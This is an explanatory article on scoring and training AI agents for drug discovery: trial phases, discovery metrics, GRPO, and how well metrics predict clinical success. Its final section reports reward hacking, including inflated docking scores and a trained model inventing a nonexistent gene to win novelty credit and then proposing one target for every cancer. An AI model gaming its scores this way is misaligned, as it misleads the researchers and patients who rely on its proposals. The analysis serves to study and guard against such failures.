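# Outcome-linked incentives for AI agents in drug discovery

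## How drugs are developed and how AI agents are scored

Outcome-linked incentives for AI agents in drug discovery tie an agent's score, its training or the payment for its work to how its drugs perform in human trials. An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes steps with tools, such as searching papers, running code or ordering experiments. These agents now propose which proteins in the body a drug should act on and design molecules to act on them.

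Clinical trials take years, so developers judge AI agents on discovery metrics, which are measures available before human testing. Examples include whether a design binds to its target in a laboratory test, how another model rates a proposal, and how many molecules a team nominates. These metrics are often poor proxies for clinical outcomes, which are the benefits and harms a drug shows in human trials. An outcome-linked reward is a score, training signal or payment that depends on the clinical outcome.

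### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target: a molecule in the body, most often a protein, whose activity contributes to a disease. For example, some cancer cells use the protein PD-L1 to avoid attack by the immune system, and a drug that blocks it can help immune cells attack them. Researchers then screen many molecules for hits, which are molecules that show a measurable effect on the target in a first laboratory test. Most hits are too weak, too toxic or too short-lived to be medicines. A hit worth improving becomes a lead. Chemists make and test variants of the lead, balancing strength against safety, stability and absorption. The molecule they choose to develop towards human trials is the candidate.

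Before any person takes the candidate, the developer tests it in animals to find harmful doses and learn how a living body processes it. The developer then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, for permission to begin human trials. Reaching that point has historically taken five to six years on average, according to *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, an article from ITIF, a Washington think tank.

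Human testing runs in three phases. The success rates below come from *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an analysis by the pharmaceutical data company Norstella that covers 2014 to 2023. The lengths are rough figures for a single trial.

| Stage | Who takes part | What the developer or regulator wants to know | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Tens of people, often healthy volunteers | Is the drug safe enough, and at what dose? | Months to about a year | 47% |
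| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work against the disease? | Up to about two years | 28% |
| Phase III | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Does it beat a placebo or the standard treatment? | One to four years | 55% |
| Regulatory review | No new patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Six months to a year | 92% |

Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 47 get through it, 13 get through Phase II, 7 get through Phase III, and between 6 and 7 win approval. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials, put the composite success rate higher, at 10.8%, but that figure covers only 2023, a year of recovery. These statistics count a drug as a success when it moves to the next stage, so a drug that a company drops because a competitor got there first counts as a failure. Norstella cites both crowded markets and difficult biology as causes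 of falling rates.

Clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). That is longer than the trials in the table suggest, partly because programmes sit idle between trials. The years before the first human dose come on top of this, so a drug that enters the market today began as an idea around fifteen years ago.

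Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small biotech companies got through Phase I in the latest three-year window, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes have completed Phase III to compare. The cohort is small, and industry-wide success rates did not change. Drugs take so long to reach the clinic that most of these programmes must have begun before language-model agents existed, so the 75% figure reflects an older generation of design software.

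### What agents do and what people still decide

Agents work mostly at the early end of this sequence. The best-documented case is Robin, a system from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search and summarise papers, and another, Finch, analyses experimental data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, started the system with the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. After a first round of reading, the system listed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each paired with a cell experiment, and a separate language model ranked them. The top-ranked plan was to make certain cells at the back of the eye better at swallowing debris, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then proposed 30 existing drugs that might have this effect, and the same model ranked those too.

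The researchers then picked the top five proposals and ran the experiment themselves, using fluorescent beads instead of the retinal material Robin had suggested because beads were easier to get. They uploaded the data and specified the kind of analysis they wanted. Finch analyzed the data, Robin suggested a follow-up experiment and a second list of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of those drugs. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already on the market in Japan, performed best.

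The size of the improvement is less clear. Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis over untreated cells, while a human analysis showed a 1.75-fold increase. The researchers describe only one difference in method, a correction for background signal, and they call that signal minimal, so most of the gap has no obvious explanation. They also found that Robin almost always called its tools in the same order, so they rewrote it as a fixed script, which makes it less autonomous than the word "agent" suggests.

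*Nature* published the work on Robin in May 2026, alongside a paper on Co-Scientist, a comparable system from Google. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) mentions further validation in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. Nature Asia reported that both teams insist a scientist would always stay involved. Robin's developers acknowledge that its proposed treatments still need preclinical tests and trials.

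Owkin, a Paris company, uses agents earlier in the process, to choose targets. Its system starts from hospital patients' data, generates far more ideas about targets than anyone could test, and ideally also designs the experiment that would confirm or refute each one. "Finding new ideas is easy and cheap, to some extent," Jonas Béal, its head of product, told the trade magazine R&D World. Validating them is slow and expensive, and laboratory time is scarce, which is why ranking matters so much in all these systems.

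Agents do much less in the stages between a promising molecule and a patient. *Beyond SMILES* (Wijaya, 2026) compared six drug-discovery agent systems, including AstraZeneca's ChatInvent and Roche's DiscoVerse, with 15 tasks from real projects. No system fully supported any task, and the best earned 16.7% of the available credit, all for partial support. None could model how animals recover over time or connect animal results to laboratory ones. The scores are low partly because Wijaya left out tasks that agents already do well. Wijaya was also the only rater and drew the tasks from work at a small company that makes peptide drugs. The gap in handling animal data is still serious, because much of the cost and risk of development lies there. People continue to decide which disease to work on, which proposals to test in the laboratory, which molecule to nominate as the candidate, how to design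 its trials and when to stop.

### The measures in use now

The easiest way to score an agent is to ask it questions with known answers. On one such benchmark, Finch got 47.9% on biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks, according to ITIF. Those results are already old. The leading models of 2026 correctly answer about three-quarters of the questions on BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. When questions have no single right answer, developers often have a model grade the responses. Wijaya put 100 pharmaceutical questions to four models and had another model grade the replies from 0 (wrong) to 3 (expert-level). A human expert rechecked 20% of the replies and found that the models tended to get the direction of an effect right but to be overconfident about its size.

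Other scores come from software that examines the molecule. A docking program fits a molecule into a pocket on a three-dimensional model of the target protein and estimates how tightly it would bind. Property predictors, trained on past measurements, estimate properties such as toxicity, solubility and absorption. An agent can query these tools thousands of times in an afternoon. Wijaya points out that current agents mostly optimize one such number or a weighted sum of several. In a weighted sum, a large gain in strength can offset a loss of safety. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes computer-only evaluations of protein models as "often of limited value", because nobody can be sure the gains carry over to real use.

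When no program can compute an answer, other models rate the agent's work. In Robin's tournament, a judging model sees two proposals at a time and picks the stronger. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, of which the system sampled 300. A statistical model then assigns each proposal a strength s, such that proposal i beats proposal j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j), and sorts the list by strength. Ghareeb and colleagues checked the judge against human experts. On average, 7.25 of its top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten, more than double what chance would give. Shown the same pair twice, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This is good evidence that the judge reliably imitates expert taste, but it doesn't establish whether expert taste picks drugs that work. Owkin uses separate judging models for novelty, feasibility and whether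 a finding would replicate.

Laboratory tests cost more, but their results are harder to dispute. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where the new proteins should attach. The model wrote programs that designed the shapes of small proteins, a specialised model supplied the amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models filtered the results. The company Onava then made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

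That 10.9% hit rate was measured on real molecules, but it depends heavily on the target, the task and the filtering. Of the 35 hits, 18 were against a single target, IL-17A, and only one was against another, TrkA, according to a Taiwanese news report, *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026). The same model reached 85% (75 of 88 designs) when the task was to write new sequences for existing small binders of a protein called MDM2. A stricter filter before the test can also raise the rate without any change in the model. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, but a fair comparison would need the same targets, filters and definition of a hit.

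Even a perfect binding rate would not answer most of a drug developer's questions. A protein can bind PD-L1 tightly, for example, and have no effect on a tumour. 羅 reports that the proteins still need to be tested for specificity (whether they bind only their target), stability, biological activity, and safety and efficacy as treatments.

Companies also measure speed and volume. ITIF cites a Boston Consulting Group study in which 5 of 15 AI-assisted candidates that entered trials got there in under four years, which is faster than the historical average. Time to candidate and the number of candidates nominated are easy to report and matter commercially, but a team can improve both by nominating worse molecules.

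### How a score changes a model

Developers can use any of these measures to train an agent as well as to grade it, usually through reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's internal weights so that better-scoring answers become more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to imitate good examples. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs only a reward signal but is harder to keep stable. A trial shows whether a drug worked but not what the ideal drug would have been, so training on clinical outcomes is conceivable only because reinforcement learning doesn't need correct answers to learn from.

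A widely used version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Suppose a model proposes four molecules for one target and a docking program scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. GRPO turns each reward r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the fourth answer more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. The advantages depend only on how answers compare within the group, so the best of four poor molecules still becomes more likely. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that round.

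Over thousands of updates this can carry a model a long way from where it started, and it may lose general knowledge or drift towards odd answers that happen to score well. Many developers therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model and train the new one to maximise

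average reward − β × KL, where KL is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

If an answer's probability rises from 10% to 50%, its log ratio is log 5, or about 1.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.16. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its old behaviour and the less it changes to increase its reward. The penalty applies equally to real improvements and to tricks, so it slows the gaming of a bad score but doesn't fix the score.

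Owkin trains its own small model, OwkinZero, by reinforcement learning. Béal told R&D World that the company's researchers derive question-and-answer pairs from patient data and reward the model when its answer matches the one in the pair. So the reward depends on what is already in the hospital records.

### Evaluation, training and payment

Clinical outcomes could enter this system as an evaluation score, a training reward or a payment. An evaluation score doesn't change the model, but people use it to decide which agent to buy or how much to trust one. A training reward changes the model's weights, and therefore what the agent proposes next time. A payment goes to the company that makes the agent or the one that uses it, and gives the maker a reason to build and test the agent differently. Eli Lilly's deal with Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, is potentially worth $2.75 billion,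 of which R&D World reports that $115 million, or about 4%, is up front.

The same measure can serve all three purposes. A laboratory could publish a binding rate to compare agents, use each binding result as a reward in training, or pay a supplier for every design that binds. These uses need different amounts of data and can tolerate different delays. Training with GRPO requires several scored answers to each of a great many questions. A buyer comparing two agents can learn something from a few dozen results, and a contract can defer payment for ten years if both companies still exist then.

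Evaluation can also easily become a form of training. Owkin cannot alter the weights of the commercial models it rents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so its engineers change the agent's behaviour by using evaluation results to rewrite the prompts and tools around the models. Béal's own benchmark for success is that more than half of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. Owkin's nearer goals are to deliver three specialist agents to the drug maker Sanofi and to increase Sanofi's use of the system.

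## How well discovery metrics predict success in trials

A score, training reward or payment based on a discovery metric can only be as good as the metric's ability to predict what happens in people. Drug researchers call this ability predictive validity and usually express it as a correlation, r, between the metric and clinical value across many candidates. A metric with r = 1 ranks candidates exactly as trials would, while at r = 0 the top-scoring candidate is no more likely to succeed than one picked at random.

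### What a better correlation is worth

Suppose a team scores N candidates and develops the one with the highest score. Call the score M and the clinical value V, and rescale both so that the average candidate sits at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If M and V are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other looks like a tilted oval, then

V = r × M + noise

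where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the score. A candidate with score m therefore has an expected clinical value of r × m. The top score among N candidates is on average e_N, the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. So

expected clinical value of the chosen candidate = r × e_N

For 100 candidates, e_N is about 2.51. If r is 0.5, the top-scoring candidate should score about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the metric, but its expected clinical value is only about 1.25 standard deviations above average.

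If r drops to 0.4, the team needs an e_N of about 3.13 to get back to an expected value of 1.25, which takes about 700 candidates. At r = 0.3, it takes about 40,000. The required number of candidates rises this fast because e_N grows slowly, from 3.24 for 1,000 candidates to 3.85 for 10,000. At r = 0.5, screening 1,000 molecules instead of 100 raises the expected value from 1.25 to 1.62. Raising r to 0.65 would give the same improvement with the original 100 molecules.

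This matters for AI agents because their most obvious advantage is volume. An agent can increase N by generating and scoring more molecules, but if it relies on a slightly worse metric to do so, the extra volume may not make up the loss. The formula also overstates the benefit of volume because it treats the candidates as independent draws. A thousand variants of one molecule share most of its strengths and faults, so they are equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent draws. Finally, the formula assumes that the relation between score and value stays linear at the extreme scores where the winner is found. An agent optimising hard against the metric is most likely to break that relation at those scores.

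### Validity against volume

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) gives a fuller version of this calculation. It calculates how often a candidate that clears a cut-off on the metric also clears a second cut-off, for being good enough to succeed in people. The first cut-off determines the volume of screening, because a team that accepts only the top thousandth of molecules has to screen about a thousand for each one it accepts. Scannell and Bosley varied the correlation, the volume and the rarity of good candidates. Over much of the range they examined, changing the correlation by 0.1 mattered more than changing the volume tenfold. When the correlation was very low, screening more molecules hardly helped.

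Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, give an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough. A team that screens 10,000 candidates with a metric at r = 0.4 has about a 5% chance that its pick will work. At r = 0.5, the chance is about 10%. To get the same improvement just by screening more candidates, the team would have to screen about 40 times as many. This multiplier is much larger than the sevenfold one in the earlier example, mainly because the team is already screening 10,000 candidates and each additional one adds less.

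Scannell and colleagues also estimate that, if all the work before Phase I is treated as one metric, raising its correlation by 0.1 can be worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars per drug entering trials, close to the effect of doubling the profit on every approved drug. These figures depend on assumed costs and profits for a typical large company. Scannell has a commercial interest in the conclusion because his consultancy has clients that sell screening and disease models. The statistical part is easy to check, since he and his colleagues published their code.

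In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk found the first useful sulfa drug by testing dyes, probably several hundred at most, in infected mice. An early version protected the mice but had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because it only became active once the body converted it. By the late 1990s companies were looking for antibacterials by screening huge libraries of compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and got five leads and no broad-spectrum candidate worth a clinical trial.

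Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 molecules at r = 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million at r = 0.2. These correlations are illustrative, and nobody measured the real ones. The later companies were also looking for drugs against a wider range of bacteria, in libraries poorly suited to the job. Still, the metric's failure has a good biological explanation. Many compounds that bound the isolated protein could not get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumped them out again. A binding score from an AI agent has the same weakness if nothing else in the process checks whether the molecule reaches its target.

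Adding more metrics doesn't reliably make up for weak ones. Scannell and Bosley modelled a series of filters, each passing the top tenth of candidates, in a pool where a tenth were good enough. One filter with a 0.9 correlation with clinical value required 14 candidates for every good one it found. Two filters at 0.7 required 33, and three at 0.6 required 70. The single filter also made fewer false picks. A second metric can make the choice worse if it closely tracks the first but barely tracks clinical value. Several AI judges trained on the same papers could easily have this problem. Independent metrics, such as strength and toxicity, add much more information, but they also reject more candidates.

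These calculations apply to discovery, where fewer than about one in ten randomly chosen candidates would succeed, and much less to choices made once trials have begun. Scannell and Bosley mostly used bell curves, and when they repeated the analysis with other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different. The bigger limitation is that they chose the correlations themselves. Their work shows the loss from a fall in correlation from 0.5 to 0.4, but a developer can't use it to find out whether a particular docking program is at 0.5, 0.4 or 0.1.

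### Why few metrics have a known correlation

Developers test very few candidates in people, and nearly all of those scored well on earlier metrics, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Even a random sample of candidates would have to be large. Scannell and colleagues note that distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 takes hundreds of candidates. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.4 with reasonable confidence would take about 1,000 per metric, if each metric is tested on its own set of candidates. No company has clinical results for close to that many molecules scored by one AI agent.

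How well a metric predicts trial success also depends on the disease. The US National Cancer Institute began routinely screening compounds against two fast-growing mouse leukaemia cell lines in 1955, and moved to 60 human cancer lines in 1985. Drugs found through this kind of testing could cure childhood leukaemias and a few other rare cancers, but did little for most patients with advanced disease. The tests worked for cancers that resembled the ones used in the screening, but cancers grow at very different rates. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more.

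How researchers run a test can matter as much as the biology. In 19 animal studies of the stroke drug tirilazad, the median delay between the stroke and treatment was ten minutes, compared with five hours in the failed human trials. An agent that used only the headline results of such studies would rate the evidence as strong.

Where a disease already has many drugs, Scannell and colleagues suggest that a laboratory test whether a metric separates past successes from failures. For other diseases, they suggest that experts estimate the correlation and give a range, for example 0.7 with a plausible range of 0.4 to 0.8. This is much better than rating a metric four out of five, because the estimate can be compared with later results. But calibrating a metric on old drugs gives little evidence about how it will perform on a new mechanism, and many developers want AI to find new mechanisms.

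Scannell and Bosley also hypothesize that researchers move on to diseases with poor models because good models lead to good drugs, which become cheap and leave little reason to develop more. They propose this as a major reason why the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Scannell and Singh (2025) make the same case in *The predictive validity crisis*. The hypothesis fits this history, but stricter regulation and competition from existing drugs could also explain much of the decline. If the hypothesis is right, AI agents will tend to work on the diseases where their metrics are least reliable.

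### Genetic support, a metric with a measured record

Drug companies can rely less on poor metrics by choosing diseases where the evidence is better. According to the trade magazine Drug Target Review, Vertex and Regeneron concentrate on diseases with exceptionally strong human genetic evidence. For example, if people born with a weakened version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may prevent or treat it. This evidence comes from humans rather than mice, and it is one of the few discovery metrics that researchers have compared with the outcomes of thousands of drug programmes.

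In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) reduced a commercial database of drug programmes added since 2000 to 29,476 target-disease pairs. In each pair, somebody had developed a drug against that target for that disease. They compared the pairs with 81,939 known links between genes and human traits, and counted a pair as genetically supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar trait. This was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%.

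Among the 13,022 pairs that had reached at least Phase I, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to end in a marketed drug. If 7.3% of programmes have genetic support and 10% of all programmes succeed, then about 23% of the supported programmes succeed, compared with 9% of the others. In the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3, so genetic support is a weak predictor even though it is among the best available.

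In most disease areas the advantage was greatest in Phases II and III and smallest in Phase I. This makes sense because genetic evidence helps show whether a target drives the disease, while Phase I mainly tests whether people can tolerate the molecule. The advantage also depended on the kind of evidence. It was 3.7-fold for evidence from a catalogue of inherited, mostly single-gene conditions, where researchers usually know which gene is responsible. In surveys of common variants across many people's genomes, the responsible gene is often uncertain. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Targets with variants likely to damage the protein itself were 2.84 times as likely to have an approved drug, compared with 1.57 times for targets whose only support was a statistical overlap with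 variants that affect molecular measurements such as gene activity. An agent that records genetic support only as present or absent would miss these differences.

Researchers discovered most of the genetic evidence after the drug programmes had begun, so companies could hardly have put more effort into particular programmes because of it. This removes one possible distortion. But it also means the 2.6 figure measures how well current genetic evidence separates past successes from past failures, which is easier than predicting future ones. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether older genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene conditions.

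The figure also compares programmes that had already reached human trials, so it doesn't measure the chance that a gene picked from a genetic study will lead to a drug, which is much lower. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues report that marketed drugs target 4 of 19 genes behind related single-gene conditions. Such drugs target only one further gene among the 217 that surveys of common variants had found before 2020, and two among the 645 found since then. An agent that proposes targets from a long list of genetic associations faces similar odds.

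### How AI-discovered drugs have done as a group

No comparable study links docking scores, model ratings or other metrics that AI agents optimise to trial results. The nearest evidence is a handful of counts of how AI-discovered drugs have done as a group. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), at the Boston Consulting Group, published an early and widely quoted count. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Meier, Markey and van Langen) describes it as a first analysis of companies built around AI, and *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, on a health-management site, summarises its results. The investment data firm PitchBook later published much the same rates, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The two sets of rates are so close that they probably come from the same data.

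One of two newer counts, the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), is the source of the 75% Phase I rate that Roland reports. Researchers checked that each programme in it had used AI. The other, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), covers the most drugs. Its figures appear in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that sells AI advice to drug companies.

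| Count | What it includes | Phase I | Phase II | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, to December 2023 | Molecules from companies built around AI | 21 of 24 succeeded (87.5%) | About 40% succeeded | Historical industry averages |
| PitchBook | Companies built around AI | 80–90% succeeded | 40% succeeded | Industry averages of 40–65% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II |
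| IQVIA Institute, latest three years | AI-enabled programmes at small companies | 75% succeeded; no counts given | About the same as the comparison group | Programmes without AI at similar companies |
| ASCO abstract, to December 2025 | 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies | 60 completed; successes not given | 8 completed; successes not given | None |

PitchBook noted that these companies had completed just ten trials. These were most likely Phase II trials, since Jayatunga and colleagues had already counted 24 in Phase I. A 40% success rate would then mean 4 successes in 10 trials. The 95% interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 17% to 69%. The true rate for AI-discovered drugs could therefore be below the industry average of 29% or more than twice that average.

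PitchBook nevertheless suggests that the overall chance of success could rise from about 8% to 18%. Multiplying success rates of 87.5% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II by Norstella's industry rates for Phase III and regulatory review gives about 18%. But a Phase II rate of 17% gives about 8%, and a rate of 69% gives about 31%. The forecast also depends on AI-discovered drugs doing as well as others in Phase III. IntuitionLabs found no approved AI-discovered drug as of July 2026, and very few that had reached Phase III.

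The IQVIA comparison is the fairest of these, because small companies differ from large ones in what they develop and how they decide to continue. But nobody can tell how precise it is without the counts. The 95% interval around 75% would be 53% to 89% for 15 out of 20, and 69% to 80% for 150 out of 200.

Counts of AI-discovered drugs in trials depend on how "AI-discovered" is defined. The ASCO count includes eight completed Phase II trials and PitchBook's apparently includes ten, although both date from around the end of 2025. The term can mean that software chose the target, designed the molecule, found a new use for an old drug or merely sped up a conventional project, and no regulator keeps an official list.

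### Better molecules or unreliable samples

One explanation for high Phase I rates and ordinary Phase II rates is that AI improves the molecule more than the choice of target. Property predictors can help designers avoid toxic or poorly absorbed molecules, which helps a drug get through Phase I. Whether blocking a particular protein will help patients is harder to predict, and there is much less data to learn from. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* lists better drug-like properties among the possible reasons for the Phase I results. Roland's description of the IQVIA cohort is also consistent with this explanation. In the largest share of programmes, AI designed a molecule for a known target, so it could not have improved the choice of target. In the genetic results, by contrast, better evidence about targets improved success rates mainly in Phases II and III.

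If this explanation is right, AI is still useful. Roland points out that if AI were merely rushing weak drugs through Phase I, those drugs should fail more often in Phase II, and they don't appear to. Even without any improvement in Phase II, the gain would be large. Of 100 programmes with a 75% success rate in Phase I and Norstella's 28% rate in Phase II, 21 would reach Phase III, compared with 13 at ordinary industry rates.

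Alternatively, the samples may be too small or too unusual to support any such explanation. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the Phase I result, since the 95% interval around 21 out of 24 runs from 69% to 96%, entirely above PitchBook's industry range. The selection of drugs is a more serious problem. Before 2020, most AI drugs in trials were existing drugs that software had matched to new diseases, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. Many of these had presumably been given to people before, and a drug with a known safety record should pass Phase I more easily. Because they entered trials earlier, they also probably make up a large part of the early results.

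Business decisions also account for many Phase I failures. A small company whose investors are waiting for news about its only drug has a strong reason to continue, while a large company with forty other drugs can more easily drop one. The IQVIA comparison controls for much of this difference by using companies of the same kind and size. It can't rule out that AI companies raise money more easily and so continue with drugs that their peers would have abandoned.

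The published counts include only eight or ten completed Phase II trials, too few to show whether AI improves success rates. Telling a true success rate of 40% from one of 28% would take nearly 120 trials, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. There is therefore almost no evidence that AI has failed to improve efficacy, while the evidence that it produces better molecules is suggestive. The most informative next step would be to report separately on programmes in which AI chose the target and those in which it only designed the molecule. If AI is getting better at choosing targets, Phase II success rates should improve in the programmes where it chose them, but an average over all "AI-enabled" drugs could hide that improvement for years.

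## How AI systems exploit discovery metrics

A molecule can score highly on a discovery metric because it is good or because the metric overrates it. The harder an AI system searches for high scores, the more overrated molecules it finds, so a strong search can make a useful metric misleading. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. This can happen without any intention to cheat.

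### Why a harder search can pick a worse candidate

Three candidates are enough to show the problem.

| Candidate | Metric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 1 |

Across the three candidates, the correlation between score and quality is 0.29, about the same as for genetic support. A team that has found only A and B will pick B, the best of the three, but if it searches further and finds C, it will pick C, the worst. Choosing the top score among all three gives a quality of 1, while choosing at random would give an average of 4.

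The same thing happens in large pools if the metric is less accurate for some molecules than for others. Suppose that

score = true quality + error

and that true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 99% of molecules, which resemble the ones used to train the predictor, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% look unfamiliar, and their error has a standard deviation of 3. Raising the cut-off then has this effect:

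| Molecules the team keeps | Share that are unfamiliar | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 2 | 7% | 1.85 |
| Score above 3 | 32% | 1.97 |
| Score above 4 | 86% | 0.96 |

A stricter cut-off helps at first but then does harm. Familiar molecules that score above 4 are excellent, with an average quality of 3.4, but they are very rare. Unfamiliar molecules score above 4 far more often, almost always because of a large error, and their average quality is only about 0.55.

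The pool stays fixed in this example, but reinforcement learning also changes the pool by making high-scoring answers more likely in the next round, so the unfamiliar 1% can grow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models generally. Early in training, a higher reward usually goes with better work. Later, the model produces outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features largely determine their scores.

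AI systems can exploit a well-known weakness in docking scores. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a 2025 article on AI drug design, explains that a generator can raise a molecule's score by attaching long, flexible, fatty chains that touch more of the protein. These chains also make the molecule harder to synthesise and worse at crossing membranes.

### Owkin's hypothesis generator

The same problem arises when the score comes from language models. Owkin's *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery* describes how the company trained a model to propose new cancer targets, and what went wrong. The project is separate from OwkinZero's question-and-answer training, but the company plans to combine the two.

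Given a research question, the model writes a proposal that names a target and sets out the biological mechanism, the patients who might benefit and the experiments to run. Five AI judges, all of them language models with access to web search, then score it:

- The novelty judge looks for earlier work on the same idea.
- The scientific rationale judge rates the biological argument and the genetic evidence.
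- The druggability judge considers whether a drug could reach the protein and act on it.
- The clinical feasibility judge estimates how long development would take.
- The revenue judge assesses the market and the competition.

The training software combines the five scores into one reward. None of the judges directly estimates the chance that the drug would help patients, though the rationale judge comes closest. "Clinical feasibility" here mostly means speed.

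Owkin compared several leading models as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It wanted judges that gave the same idea the same score each time and could distinguish good ideas from outstanding ones. Their scores were consistent for druggability and revenue but varied more for novelty and clinical feasibility. Consistency is useful, but consistent scores can still be wrong because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

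Owkin trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The training method, GRPO, rewards each answer according to how it compares with others in its group. The reported run took 60 steps, or about three hours on two graphics processors.

In early experiments, the model proposed treating liver cancer with an antibody–drug conjugate (an antibody carrying a toxic drug) aimed at a gene called TREG3R. The biological explanation was plausible, and the novelty judge gave the proposal a high score. But TREG3R doesn't exist. A literature search finds no earlier work on an invented gene, so the proposal looked novel. Owkin fixed this by adding software that runs before the judges score a proposal. It looks up the proposed target in tables of known genes and checks that the proposal answers the question. A proposal that fails gets a reward of 0.

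In the other failure, the model was proposing the same target, CXCR4, for every type of cancer after one pass through the training questions. The gene table can't catch this because CXCR4 is a real human gene. The scoring doesn't discourage it either if the judges see one proposal at a time, since each may look reasonable on its own.

GRPO can make such a collapse hard to escape. Once every proposal in a group names CXCR4, the group has no alternative that could score better. The remaining differences in reward come from wording and from noise in the judges, and GRPO magnifies them when it divides by the group's small standard deviation. Owkin attributes the collapse to too little variety in the model's answers during training. It fixed the problem by restoring the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. Many recent GRPO projects had dropped that penalty to save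 computation. Molecule generators can collapse in a similar way, according to *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review.

With both repairs, the average score on questions kept out of training rose from 0.47 to 0.63. GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, scored 0.57 on the same questions without any special training. Owkin concludes that a small model trained under strict biological rules can outperform a large general one at this work.

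The gain may be real, but the evidence so far shows only that the model got better at satisfying five judges. The improvement carried over to held-out questions, but the same kind of judges graded the answers in training and in the final test. If training taught the model to write in a way that these judges overrate, the final score would rise just as it did. The comparison with GPT-5 has the same weakness, because only the small model had been trained against the judges. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on AI feedback can learn to cater to its judge's blind spots. Owkin reports that the trained model's targets are more specific and that its scientists could take them into the laboratory. Specific proposals are easier to test than vague ones, but Owkin gives no laboratory results or blind ratings by experts.

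### Evidence from molecular design

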